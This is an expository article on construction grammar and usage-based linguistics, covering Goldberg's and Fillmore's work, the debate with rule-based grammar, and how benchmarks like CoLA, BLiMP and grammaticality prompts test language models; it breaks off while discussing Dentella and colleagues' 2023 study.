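# Construction Grammar and Usage-Based Linguistics as a Basis for Testing Language Understanding in Language Models

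## Constructions and the usage-based view of language

Construction grammar is a family of linguistic theories which hold that a speaker's knowledge of a language consists of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a meaning or function. *Constructions*, a 2003 review article by the linguist Adele Goldberg, quotes the sentence "She smiled herself an upgrade" from a novel by Douglas Adams. Smiling does not normally have a recipient, and it would be strange for a dictionary to list "obtain by smiling" as a sense of "smile". English speakers still understand that the woman got an upgrade by smiling. That part of the meaning comes from the arrangement of a subject, a verb and two objects, as in "He gave her a Coke", which English speakers have learned to connect with someone receiving something. The arrangement together with that meaning is a construction.

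Usage-based linguistics, a related field, studies where constructions come from. Its proponents hold that speakers build constructions from the language they hear and use, so how often they meet a pattern, and in what contexts, shapes what they know. Since about 2020, researchers have drawn on both construction grammar and usage-based linguistics to test how well language models handle English and other languages.

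Constructions differ in size and in how much of their wording is fixed:

| Construction | Example | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Word part | "pre-", as in "pregame" | the word it attaches to |
| Word | "avocado" | nothing |
| Fixed idiom | "going great guns" | nothing, or almost nothing |
| Half-filled idiom | "jog someone's memory" | whose memory it is |
| Half-filled pattern | "X is the new Y" | X and Y |
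| Sentence pattern | "He baked her a muffin" | every position |

A slot is an open position in a construction. The more of a construction consists of slots, the more schematic it is, so "avocado" is not schematic and the pattern behind "He baked her a muffin" is highly schematic. What can fill a slot is limited, often by meaning. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, point out that "X is the new Y" works when X now plays the cultural role Y used to play. "50 is the new 40" makes sense, but "Orange is the new oil" mostly doesn't, even though its parts of speech are fine. In the two-object pattern, the recipient must be capable of receiving something, so "Liza sent Stan a book" is good English but "Liza sent storage a book" is not.

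### "Let alone"

Any grammar made of general rules plus a dictionary leaves out the expressions that a person could fail to know while knowing everything else about the language. *Regularity and Idiomaticity in Grammatical Constructions* (Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor, 1988) describes these expressions as an appendix to the grammar and argues that the appendix is very large and well organised. Much of it is open-ended. English speakers can make unlimited new sentences on the pattern of "The bigger they come, the harder they fall", so nobody could learn them all one at a time. The paper's main example, the phrase "let alone", takes up most of its 38 pages.

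In "He didn't make colonel, let alone general", the listener has to rebuild a full second statement from the single word "general" and infer that if he did not reach colonel, he certainly did not reach general. For this to work, the two statements must sit at different points on a scale, here military rank. Logical consequence alone is not enough. If Fred does not have an odd number of books, then he does not have seventy-five, yet "Fred doesn't have an odd number of books, let alone seventy-five" sounds wrong. Fillmore and colleagues make a near-identical sentence acceptable by imagining a lottery in which every odd number wins a small prize and number 75 wins the big one, which creates a scale of winnings. Sometimes only the situation supplies the scale. Someone who hears "She didn't get to Berlin, let alone Warsaw" will conclude that she was travelling east, and will conclude that she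 was travelling west if the cities are swapped.

They also made the notion of a scale exact. Suppose four professors are ranked by learning and four languages by difficulty. Anyone who can read a language can also read every easier one, and whatever one professor can read, every more learned professor can read too. The sixteen statements of the form "professor P can read language L" then form a grid in which some statements entail others. One statement is stronger than another if it entails the other but is not entailed by it. If Brilliant is one of the professors, "Brilliant can read Hittite" is stronger than "Brilliant can read French". With "can't" the order reverses, because a professor who can't read French can't read Hittite either. A "let alone" sentence needs two statements from the same grid, both positive or both negative, with the stronger one first. "Brilliant can't read French,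 let alone Hittite" meets these conditions because both statements are negative and the stronger one, about French, comes first.

The phrase also fits best in negative contexts, with expressions such as "not", "doubt", "barely" and "too tired to", which also allow the word "any". In early drafts the three linguists treated this as a firm requirement, but they then found sentences people had actually said that contain no negative word, such as "You've got enough material there for a whole semester, let alone a week". They speculate that the speaker is answering someone who has just doubted that there is enough for a week, and that contradicting the doubt makes the context negative enough. They also allow that the restriction may not exist for some speakers.

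Syntactically, "let alone" looks like a conjunction such as "and" and often behaves like one, but not always. "Shrimp and squid Moishe won't eat" is possible English, while "Shrimp let alone squid Moishe won't eat" is not. "Let alone" also cannot replace "but" in "Max won't eat shrimp but Minnie will". A speaker can pair several things at once and choose where to split the sentence, so "Fred wouldn't order shrimp, let alone Louise squid" means the same as "Fred, let alone Louise, wouldn't order shrimp, let alone squid". Fillmore and colleagues found only one other English construction that allows this, the one with "not ... but ...".

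"Let alone" also has a typical use in conversation. A parent who is asked whether the children had their breakfast on time may reply, "I barely got up in time to eat lunch, let alone cook breakfast." The part about breakfast answers the question, and the part about lunch gives more information than the question required. A full description of "let alone" has to cover its word order, scale, negative setting and use in conversation together, and much of this does not follow from anything else a learner of English knows.

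At a minimum, the study of "let alone" supports the conclusion that speakers store some large, complex patterns along with their meanings and conditions of use. Fillmore and colleagues also hoped that the tools that describe "let alone" could describe the ordinary parts of grammar, with a plain phrase like "red ball" as the limiting case in which nothing special is attached. A single phrase could hardly establish this. In a 2003 review, Goldberg turned the hope into an argument about learning. Every linguist accepts that children learn the odd constructions from what they hear. Ordinary patterns are more regular and more frequent, so they ought to be easier to learn, and there is then no need to suppose that children are born with them. This is a good argument that children could learn all of grammar this way, but it takes studies of children to show whether they do.

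### Sentence patterns with meanings of their own

*Constructions* (Goldberg, 1995), a book that shares its title with the later review, extends the argument from unusual expressions like "let alone" to ordinary English sentences, which a sceptic could otherwise still attribute to verbs and general rules. It covers argument structure constructions, the sentence patterns that express who did what to whom. The two-object pattern ("Hana gave Martin the salt") means roughly that X causes Y to receive Z. The caused-motion pattern ("Laura put the book on the table") means that X causes Y to move somewhere, and the resultative pattern ("Pat sliced the box open") means that X causes Y to become something.

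The rival account starts from the verb. Putting involves someone who puts, a thing and a place, so a sentence with "put" has three matching phrases, and the pattern itself need not contribute any meaning. This works well for "put" but not for "Elena sneezed the foam off the cappuccino", an example that Goldberg (1998), in *The Relationships Between Verbs and Constructions*, credits to Kathleen Ahrens. If the verb determined everything, "sneeze" would need a special sense, "to cause something to move by sneezing". Goldberg finds such a sense implausible. She argues that if verbs had this kind of meaning, some language should have a separate verb for it, unrelated to its verb for sneezing, and she says that one does not find such verbs. She cites no survey of languages, so others could overturn this observation. On her account, "sneeze" keeps its everyday meaning, the pattern contributes the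 idea that someone made something move, and the sneeze is the means. Linguists use the term coercion when a construction pushes a word into an unusual reading.

If sentence patterns carry meaning, a dictionary can list fewer meanings for common verbs. Goldberg (2001) repeats the book's list of eight uses of "kick", including "Pat kicked the wall", "Pat kicked the football into the stadium" and "Pat kicked Bob black and blue". The kicking is the same each time, so one meaning for "kick" and a handful of patterns, which English needs anyway for other verbs, can replace eight dictionary entries. The patterns may also help children learn verbs. A child who hears "Pat kicked Chris the ball" without knowing the verb can infer from the two objects that something changed hands, and then look for the action that caused it. Elsewhere Goldberg proposes that the central meanings of simple sentence patterns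 are kinds of event basic to human experience, such as something causing a change of place or state.

Verbs cannot combine freely with patterns. "The bottle floated into the cave" cannot describe a bottle bobbing in a bowl of water that somebody carries into the cave, because the floating has to be how the bottle got there. Goldberg's 1998 paper examines the idea that verb and pattern must always have such a causal link, and finds that most cases fit it but some do not. "Pat denied Chris a popsicle" has the two-object form, which normally means transfer, but Chris receives nothing. Goldberg's explanation is that denying still evokes the scene of giving that it cancels. That seems right for this example, but it makes the theory harder to falsify, because the pattern now means "transfer, unless the verb cancels it" instead of "transfer".

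### What counts as a construction

Goldberg has defined "construction" in three ways, which she presents together in the opening chapter of *Explain Me This* (Goldberg, 2019). In 1995, she counted a pairing of form and meaning as a construction only if something about it was not predictable from its parts or from other constructions, so "let alone" qualified but "red ball" did not. By 2006 she thought this was too narrow, because people clearly remember common expressions that have nothing unusual about them. She kept the original criterion but added that speakers also store fully predictable patterns if these occur often enough, though the definition includes no frequency threshold.

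In 2019 Goldberg dropped the test of predictability and redefined constructions as "emergent clusters of lossy memory traces". "Lossy" is a computing term for compression that discards some detail. On this view, each sentence a person hears leaves an incomplete trace in memory. Traces with similar form, function and context overlap, and a construction is such an overlap. This definition removes the awkward threshold, along with any sharp line between one construction and the next.

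Haspelmath (2023), in *On what a construction is*, thinks the term "construction" is used too broadly. He observes that linguists include words in their definitions of the term but do not otherwise call a word a construction, and he would reserve the name for patterns with at least one open slot. He also wants it to refer to the conventions of a community, not to what individuals remember. If speakers store every example they hear, and everything they store is a construction, then every use of language is a construction. Weissweiler and colleagues, who write about language models, keep the broad sense and count any learned association between a formal pattern and a range of related functions, including words. The disagreement about whether words count is mostly about labels. The point about conventions matters more for testing a language model, because the test needs a form and a meaning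 on which English speakers agree, however each of them stores it.

### Learning from use

The definition of 2019 owes a good deal to usage-based linguistics. Ronald Langacker, who brought in the term "usage-based" in the 1980s, held that each use of a pattern strengthens it in memory. This strengthening is entrenchment. (In research on how children stop overextending verbs the word has a narrower sense, the idea that every use of a verb that a child hears counts as evidence against the uses the child never hears.)

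Joan Bybee's work on frequency shows why it helps to count how often a form is used separately from how many different words a pattern occurs with. Frequent forms such as "kept" stay in memory and resist change, while rarer ones like "wept" drift towards the regular "weeped". Patterns that occur with many different words, such as the "-ed" ending, spread to new ones. Frequency also affects pronunciation and learning. According to a 2004 study by Gahl and Garnsey that Goldberg cites, speakers tend to shorten the pronunciation of a verb when it appears in its most frequent construction. Turkish speakers use the passive far more than English speakers do, and Weissweiler and colleagues note that Turkish children learn it far earlier.

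Michael Tomasello studied how this process begins in children. In a diary of his daughter's second year, "cut" appeared in only one frame, followed by the thing being cut, while the similar verb "draw" appeared in several. She seemed to be learning how to use each verb separately, with no general pattern for verbs and objects yet. Later evidence is mixed. Goldberg reports that many studies find children more conservative than adults, while others find that they generalise more broadly. She attributes this to children being worse at comparing the sentences they have heard, so that they sometimes miss similarities and sometimes miss differences.

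If speakers learn constructions from use, categories such as noun, subject and object need not be the same in every language. William Croft, who takes this idea furthest, argues that no test identifies these categories in every language. Even within English, different tests can give different results. In "Jack weighs 160 pounds", "160 pounds" follows the verb as an object would, but nobody says "160 pounds was weighed by Jack". Croft treats constructions as basic and defines a category as whatever fills a given slot in a construction.

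All these linguists picture the result as a network rather than a list. The sentence "What did Liza buy the child?" combines the two-object pattern with a question pattern, several other patterns, and the words themselves. The network also includes both general patterns and particular instances that speakers know by heart. For example, someone who can put a new verb into the two-object pattern also remembers "throw someone a bone" as a ready-made phrase.

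In this literature, "gradient" means coming in degrees. "Explain me this" is understandable but odd, and speakers differ over how odd. Part of the oddness comes from hearing "explain this to me" so often in its place, an effect linguists call statistical preemption. Productivity, the extent to which speakers extend a construction to new words, is also gradient: the possessive "'s" attaches to nearly any noun phrase, while "-ment", as in "replacement", hardly forms new words any more. Functionalist explanations of grammar appeal to what people use language for. For example, speakers want to be understood but also to save effort, so they leave out the "that" in "I think that she left" more readily when listeners already expect a clause to follow.

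### Language models and surprisal

A language model can be used to measure how predictable a word is from its context. It is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, trained to predict missing pieces of text. *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues, 2024) compares this training to fill-in-the-blank exercises in a classroom. Some models fill a blank using the words on both sides of it. The models behind chatbots use the text so far to predict what comes next. They assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in their vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities at each step: P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁), where the bar means "given". Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability,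 −log₂ P when measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits, and the surprisal of a sentence is the sum over its tokens. After "He didn't make colonel, let", the word "alone" should have a low surprisal in any model that has learned the phrase. A high surprisal is harder to interpret, because rare words and unlikely events, such as someone sneezing the foam off a cappuccino, raise surprisal just as bad grammar does.

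## How the constructionist account differs from rule-based grammar

Construction grammar developed in opposition to an older view in which a dictionary supplies words and general rules arrange them into sentences. The most influential version of this view is generative grammar, a research tradition Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s. Generative linguists try to write down an explicit system that produces all the sentences of a language and nothing else.

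### Rules, Merge and compositional meaning

Early generative grammars relied on phrase-structure rules, each of which lists the parts of a phrase. Three of them, with a tiny dictionary, are enough for "The rabbit nibbled the carrot":

- S → NP VP: a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase.
- NP → Det N: a noun phrase consists of a determiner and a noun.
- VP → V NP: a verb phrase consists of a verb and a noun phrase.
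- Dictionary: Det → the; N → rabbit, carrot; V → nibbled.

A derivation starts from S and replaces symbols until only words remain: NP VP, then Det N VP, then Det N V NP, then Det N V Det N, then the sentence. The same rules also produce "The carrot nibbled the rabbit". Chomsky wanted grammar to be independent of whether a sentence makes sense. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) he argued that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had presumably never heard either. Adding the rule VP → V S, for verbs like "thinks", lets sentences contain other sentences without limit, so the number of possible sentences becomes infinite.

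Rules this loose would also allow "The rabbit slept the carrot", so a grammar needs some record of which verbs take an object. Müller and Wechsler (2014), in *Lexical Approaches to Argument Structure*, describe a 1980s framework that did this with numbers. "Laugh" had the number 2 and fitted only verb-phrase rule 2, which has no object. "Read" had the number 3 and fitted a rule with one object.

Chomsky later replaced the phrase-structure rules with a single operation called Merge, which takes two items and forms a set from them. Merging "the" and "carrot" gives {the, carrot}. Merging that with "nibbled" gives {nibbled, {the, carrot}}, and merging the result with {the, rabbit} gives the whole sentence, apart from details such as tense. Merge can also reuse something already inside the structure. In "What did the rabbit nibble?", "what" starts out as the object of "nibble" and merges a second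 time at the front.

Rule-based grammar builds meaning in the same steps. The principle of compositionality holds that the words of a sentence and the rules that combine them determine its meaning. The logician Richard Montague made this precise in the early 1970s by pairing rules for form with rules for meaning. In this style of analysis, "nibbled" is a function that takes the thing nibbled and then the nibbler, written λy.λx.nibble(x, y). The verb-phrase rule supplies the carrot, *c*, and gives λx.nibble(x, c), the property of having nibbled the carrot. The sentence rule supplies the rabbit, *r*, and gives nibble(r, c). Swapping the noun phrases gives nibble(c, r), which means that the carrot nibbled the rabbit.

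In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used compositionality to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "The girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that people build both sentences from the same parts, so a word must make "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs. They thought a network that only learned associations could master one sentence and not the other. They also conceded that nobody knows exactly how compositional natural languages are.

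Constructions have only a small role in this tradition. One example is the passive, as in "The carrot was nibbled by the rabbit". On the theory Chomsky set out in 1981, every pronounced noun phrase needs case, the property that distinguishes "she" from "her". A passive participle cannot give case to its object, so the object moves to the subject position, where it can get case. The same requirement explains why "the rabbit" moves from its starting position next to "to be hungry" in "The rabbit seems to be hungry". Given these general principles, linguists need no rule specific to the passive. Chomsky came to call the passive and the relative clause "taxonomic artifacts", meaning convenient labels that are not part of the theory itself.

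### "X is the new Y"

Weissweiler and colleagues define a rule as a generalisation with variables that any item of the right type can fill, whatever the context. Following the psychologist Steven Pinker, they add that frequency and similarity have no effect on rules. In their comparison, rules contain only variables, while an open-ended construction can still require a particular word, such as "way" in "He charmed his way into the meeting". Rules have abstract functions at most, while constructions can also be used to greet people or express disapproval. They also describe constructions as forming a large network of related patterns, rather than a short list as rules do.

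The two accounts also differ over what may fill an open position. A variable in a rule accepts anything of the right grammatical category, while a slot in a construction can have almost any kind of restriction, including one on how words sound. For example, simple verbs fit the two-object pattern better than Latin-sounding ones, so "She told them something" is fine and "She proclaimed them something" is odd. The ending "-er" attaches to most one-syllable adjectives that come in degrees, as in "calmer", but nobody says that one pipe is "benter" than another.

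The main example is "X is the new Y". A phrase-structure rule for it would be something like S → NP is the new NP, which allows "Semiconductor chips are the new oil" and "Orange is the new oil" equally. The construction favours the first, because a listener has to find the cultural role that X has taken over from Y. For chips and oil, that role could be the resource that every economy depends on, and for "Orange is the new black" it is the fashionable colour that goes with everything.

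Requiring X and Y to be the same sort of thing is not enough to make "X is the new Y" sound natural. "103 is the new 101" pairs two numbers but still needs an unusual context, such as a university that has renumbered its introductory course. The pattern also doesn't behave like a statement in logic. If orange now fills the role black once had, then black once filled the role orange has now, so "Black is the old orange" should mean the same thing as "Orange is the new black", but English speakers don't use it that way.

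The example shows that restricting the slots by grammatical category alone is not enough. A linguist could still write a rule for "X is the new Y" and attach the meaning about cultural roles to it, but that rule would effectively be a construction. Conversely, if a language has a fully abstract rule, Weissweiler and colleagues accept it as a fully abstract construction.

Constructionists also reject the inference that rules must determine the meanings of new sentences because people largely agree on them. People agree on what a pointing finger refers to as well, and they work that out from the situation. Similarly, someone who says "The Persian cat is on the mat" to help a friend find the animal is not claiming that it is a pedigree Persian or that all of it is on the mat. Agreement can therefore exist without rules. This does not explain why people who understand "John loves the girl" also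 understand "The girl loves John", which is the stronger argument for compositional rules, but constructions with open slots can explain that too.

### Whether generative rules fit the definition

The definition fits Pinker's use of "rule" and the rules of arithmetic, but it describes much generative grammar poorly. Chomsky's 1965 grammar already specified the contexts in which each verb could appear, so that "sleep" could not take an object and "frighten" required an animate one. Other generative linguists allowed individual rules to have their own meanings. According to Müller and Wechsler, the framework that numbered its verbs had a specific rule for interpreting passive sentences. Calling rules an unstructured list also misrepresents theories in which a few principles interact to produce the passive.

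The claim about frequency is fairer, though it needs qualifying. Charles Yang, a generative linguist, has proposed that children count exceptions before they adopt a rule. A rule that could apply to N words becomes productive only if the number of exceptions is at most N divided by the natural logarithm of N. The limit is 4 exceptions for 10 words and 21 for 100. In his account, frequency, meaning how many different words follow a pattern, decides whether the child adopts the rule, which then applies to rare and common words alike. Ted Briscoe and Ann Copestake went further in 1999 and attached probabilities to words derived by rule, because some of their rules were much less productive than others.

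In one sense of "rule", frequency should not matter. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, in *Rules of Grammar*, points out that an everyday rule, such as the rule that a bishop moves diagonally, sets a standard that people can meet or break. Chess players could move bishops rarely or often without changing the rule. Pullum thinks that a grammar should likewise define what is correct in a language, and that linguists went wrong when they began treating it purely as a fact about brains. On his view, a grammar that ignored frequency could be good. The constructionist criticism applies only to rules as a theory of what speakers have in their heads, or as the standard for a test that claims to measure humanlike language.

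### Evidence from speakers

In an older sorting experiment by Healy and Miller, people who grouped sentences by meaning relied more on the verb than on the subject, which suggested that the verb is the main determinant of sentence meaning. The experiment did not compare the verb with the sentence pattern. To test whether patterns also have meaning for English speakers, Bencini and Goldberg (2000), in *The Contribution of Argument Structure Constructions to Sentence Meaning*, crossed four verbs ("throw", "slice", "get" and "take") with four patterns to make 16 sentences. "Chris threw Linda the pencil" shared its verb with "Lyn threw the box apart" and its pattern with a two-object sentence about slicing.

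Participants had to sort the sentences into four groups by overall meaning. They could sort them perfectly by verb or by pattern, and changing one sort into the other would mean moving 12 of the 16 sentences. Participants produced sorts by pattern, even though people usually sort by a single obvious feature, which should have favoured the verb because the four "throw" sentences visibly share a word. Beginning learners of English tend to sort by verb, and advanced learners by pattern.

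This is good evidence that adults notice what sentences with the same pattern have in common, but weaker evidence that they store the pattern's meaning separately from the verb's. "Chris threw Linda the pencil" would also mean transfer if "throw" had a derived form for throwing things to people.

In *The Semantics of Syntactic Frames* (2006), Edward Kako gave people sentences like "The rom gorped the blick to the dax", in which only the grammatical words and endings are English, and asked them to rate what sort of event "gorping" was likely to be. Their ratings varied with the pattern around the verb, and since the verb was invented, the differences must have come from the pattern. However, readers could have inferred the meaning from real verbs that occur in the same pattern, such as "send" and "pass", and the word "to" suggests a destination by itself. The results show that not all of the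 meaning comes from the verb in the sentence, but they leave open whether the rest comes from a stored pattern or from other verbs.

*Predicting the Dative Alternation* (2007), by Joan Bresnan and colleagues, examines how English speakers choose between "give him the book" and "give the book to him". Linguists had often explained the difference as one of meaning, with some combinations ruled out altogether. Bresnan's team collected 2,360 examples from recorded telephone conversations and coded each for factors such as whether the recipient was a pronoun, whether it was alive, whether the speakers had already mentioned it and how long it was compared with the thing given. They then fitted a logistic regression, in which each factor adds to or subtracts from a score *s*, and the probability of the version with "to" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 means an even chance, and 2 means about 88 per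 cent.

The model predicted the choice correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for always guessing the two-object version. Speakers tend to put the short, familiar, definite and animate participant first, so the choice depends on many weak preferences acting together. Some sentences that linguists had ruled out are only rare. For example, people do write "give the creeps to someone" when the recipient is a long phrase.

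Bresnan's result is hard to reconcile with any account in which a yes-or-no rule decides which version a speaker uses. It doesn't show that the two versions differ in meaning, since most of the factors concern the people and things being talked about. It also doesn't refute a grammar that permits both versions and leaves the choice to what generative linguists call performance.

### Competence and performance

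Chomsky distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge, which also depends on memory, attention and habit. If gradient judgments belong to performance, they don't count as evidence against a grammar of strict rules. People's ratings can be gradient even when the underlying category is not. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, though both are equally odd. Sentences can also be grammatical but nearly impossible to follow, such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", which obeys the rules for relative clauses.

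The distinction is reasonable when there is independent evidence about the limit, as there is for memory in the mouse sentence. Pullum considers it less useful as a general defence. He imagines someone writing that a scandal was a disaster "from which" a presidency never recovered "from". Readers may not notice the second "from". Pullum argues that saying one part of the brain rejects the sentence while another accepts it only proposes two opposing hypothetical mechanisms, and does not explain what makes the sentence incorrect.

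Constructionists can also point out that much of the gradience in argument structure depends on particular verbs in particular patterns, whereas the effect of a memory limit should not depend on the verb. Linguistic training also seems to change people's judgments. Weissweiler and colleagues cite Ewa Dąbrowska's 2010 finding that, for questions and similar sentences with a long-distance link, ordinary people's judgments depended more on the choice of words than linguists' did. A rule-based theorist can respond in two ways. If the theorist treats facts about verbs and their frequencies as outside grammar, most acceptability data cannot count against the theory. If the theorist puts those facts in the dictionary, as Briscoe and Copestake did, the theory differs little from construction grammar.

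### What constructions explain

*Explanation and Constructions* (Goldberg, 2013) reports objections from a 2013 commentary by David Adger, a linguist at Queen Mary University of London. Adger argued that constructionists had given no good reason to prefer general learning abilities to universal grammar, the idea that children are born with knowledge specific to language. He also argued that one can believe in constructions without believing that general abilities are enough to learn them, and that generative grammar can already connect form with function by adding abstract features to sentence structure.

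Goldberg grants that the two beliefs are independent. Her main reply is that people need categorisation, social understanding and statistical learning for other purposes, so a theory that uses only these assumes less. She also doubts that evolution would have produced detailed inborn constraints on word order, since nobody's survival or reproduction depends on forming questions correctly. The list of added features would become very long. The "way" pattern alone would need an inborn feature for creating a path and moving along it.

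She then tries to explain some similarities between languages without assuming that grammar is inborn. In simple active sentences, languages tend to put the doer and the thing affected in prominent positions. Babies attend to both before they speak. Nine-month-olds attribute intentions to a moving circle on a screen, and six-month-olds attend more to changes of state than to changes of motion. She considers other supposed universals too strong. One is that a verb with two participants should appear with two phrases, but Japanese and Korean speakers freely leave out obvious participants, and English speakers can say "Tigers only kill at night".

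This is a persuasive account of where the doer goes, but it barely addresses the harder constraints Adger had in mind, such as the limits on how far "what" can move in a question. For those, Goldberg offers a research programme of explaining each constraint by its function or its history. Even an accurate description of a construction doesn't explain why children arrive at it. Cappelle (2024) raises a related worry from inside the field in *Can Construction Grammar Be Proven Wrong?*, warning constructionists against complacency and reminding them that a theory should be falsifiable.

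### Patterns stored with verbs

Müller and Wechsler accept that language contains meaningful patterns such as "student after student" and "Off with his head!", but they deny that argument structure works this way. On their account, a verb's entry includes a list of the phrases it combines with, and lexical rules create new entries from old ones. One such rule takes the entry for "bake", which has a baker and a thing baked, and creates an entry that adds a recipient, as in "Pat baked Bill a cake".

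They first answer Goldberg's argument that storing the pattern with the verb requires absurd verb senses. For "Mary kicked Joe the ball", a lexical rule produces the meaning cause(kick(x, y), receive(z, y)), in which an event of kicking causes an event of receiving. Goldberg's account assigns the same combined meaning, so the lexical rule does not need an unanalysed sense "cause to receive by kicking". Goldberg's account also has to restrict how verbs and patterns combine, since it must record that "dine" takes no object, "eat" may take one and "devour" must. It stores a link between verb and pattern wherever the lexical account stores an extra verb entry.

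They then support their own side with evidence from coordination and word formation. Speakers can join two verbs with "and" if the verbs take the same kinds of phrases, as in the attested "offered and made me a wonderful espresso". On its own, "offer" takes a recipient and a thing, but "make" ordinarily takes only a thing. "Make" must therefore have gained its recipient before "and" joined the two verbs, and before any sentence pattern could supply one. In word formation, the German ending "-bar", like English "-able", attaches productively only to verbs with a direct object, which is easy to state if a verb's entry lists its objects.

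One of Müller and Wechsler's reviewers noted that a construction could combine with "make" first and give the same result. They agree, but say that this would be a lexical rule under another name. They make a similar concession in *Two Sides of the Same Slim Boojum*, their 2014 reply to critics, where they object to other mechanisms only when these are meant to replace lexical rules. Constructionists have answered the related criticism that freely combining verbs and patterns allows too many sentences. *Cognitive Vs. Generative Construction Grammar* argues that lexical rules have the same problem, which disappears if grammar is modelled as a way of solving communicative problems.

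Müller and Wechsler have the stronger argument about "offered and made", at least against constructions tied to a whole clause, but the dispute matters less for testing. They point out that "give", "tell" and "send" appear in the two-object pattern far more often than chance would predict, and "make" and "do" less often, but that these counts cannot show whether the verb or the pattern carries the meaning of transfer. Counts of what a language model gets right cannot show this either.

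### What to expect on a new sentence

The accounts do make different predictions if one compares constructions with the strict version of rules, in which words have fixed meanings and variables accept anything of the right category:

| New sentence | Strict rules and fixed word meanings | Constructions |
|---|---|---|
| "The rom gorped the dax a blick" | Well formed if "gorp" takes two objects; the event is unknown | Well formed; the dax probably received a blick |
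| "Elena sneezed the foam off the cappuccino" | Ill formed, unless "sneeze" has a second entry | Understandable; sneezing moved the foam |
| "Explain them the problem" | Either allowed or not, depending on the entry for "explain" | Understandable but odd, because "explain the problem to them" is usual |
| "Orange is the new oil" | As good as "Orange is the new black" | Odd until someone supplies a shared role |

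Müller and Wechsler's lexical rules would give the same interpretations as the right-hand column for "gorped" and "sneezed", so success on those sentences cannot favour constructions over lexical rules. It can only suggest that a speaker or model does not get all its meaning from individual words.

The two accounts also treat new words differently. A strict rule for adjectives gives "a blonky gravimin" only the meaning "a gravimin that is blonky". When Weissweiler and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what the phrase could mean, one of its suggestions was someone who absurdly pretends to be serious, perhaps because "gravimin" sounds like "gravity". Speakers who know a network of similar words could make the same sort of guess.

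Testers can most easily go wrong when interpreting the effects of verb frequency. Someone applying a strict rule should handle a rare verb in the two-object pattern as well as "give". Constructionists expect speakers to do best with "give", do well with verbs of similar meaning and hesitate over distant ones. A model whose scores fall as verbs become rarer therefore fails by the rule-based standard but behaves normally by the constructionist one. But scores would also fall for a model that had only memorised common phrases. To tell these apart, a tester needs people's ratings of the same sentences, to check whether the model scores low on the verbs that make people hesitate.

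## What common language benchmarks assume

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed scoring method, which lets researchers compare language models. Weissweiler and colleagues argue that the designers of many well-known benchmarks assumed rule-based grammar, so a model could lose marks for treating language the way people do. One of their examples is GLUE, a 2018 collection of tasks for ranking models. More than half of its tasks tested grammaticality, inference and similar skills. Most of the models that scored badly on such tasks are now several years old, but researchers still build tests on the same assumptions.

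### Yes-or-no grammaticality

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (2019), consists of single English sentences labeled "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a model has to predict the label. "Explain them the problem" would have to get one label or the other, even if many speakers were unsure about it. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (2020), contains about 67,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature being tested. A typical pair is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". The model gets the item right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

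*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) shows why the two sentences have to match so closely. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ (a surprisal of 49 bits) and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵ (55 bits). The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. In the pair about the keys, everything before the verb is identical. A program that used only the last few words before the verb would choose "is" to agree with "cabinet". Some pairs in BLiMP are less demanding, and a simple program that counts short sequences of words does fairly well on some parts of the benchmark.

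In both benchmarks, the designers treat a sentence as either belonging to English or not. Weissweiler and colleagues object that people's judgments come in degrees and vary with frequency, plausibility, context and the other ways a speaker could have put it. They cite a 2024 study by Juzek, who found that people give graded ratings even to sentences from linguistics textbooks, which ought to be clear cases. They also object to generating sentences from templates, as BLiMP's designers did, because this makes sense only if words of the same category are interchangeable.

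The objection that acceptability comes in degrees is stronger against CoLA than against BLiMP, which only requires one sentence in each pair to be more acceptable than the other. But a BLiMP score still gives the same weight to a pair that people find almost equally acceptable and a pair in which one sentence is gibberish.

### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

The best-known argument over grammaticality tests began with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), by Dentella, Günther and Leivada. They asked three OpenAI models, two versions of GPT-3 and the ChatGPT of early 2023, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They tested 80 sentences, ten times each per model. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical, and the set covered eight phenomena, such as the order of adjectives and the use of words like "any". The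 models answered correctly 57 per cent of the time. They answered "yes" 75 per cent of the time, which helped them on the grammatical sentences, but none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical ones.

The answers also changed from one attempt to the next. Dentella and colleagues counted both the changes and the minority answers, because ten answers split evenly between yes and no can contain anywhere from one change to nine. On average, nearly two of a model's ten answers to a sentence went against its majority answer. Eighty native speakers who answered the same question were steadier and far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences, and they improved with repetition. A follow-up, *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), used the same measures and found that ChatGPT-4 gave steadier answers than ChatGPT-3.5 or Google's Bard, though all three were steadier on grammatical sentences than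 on ungrammatical ones.

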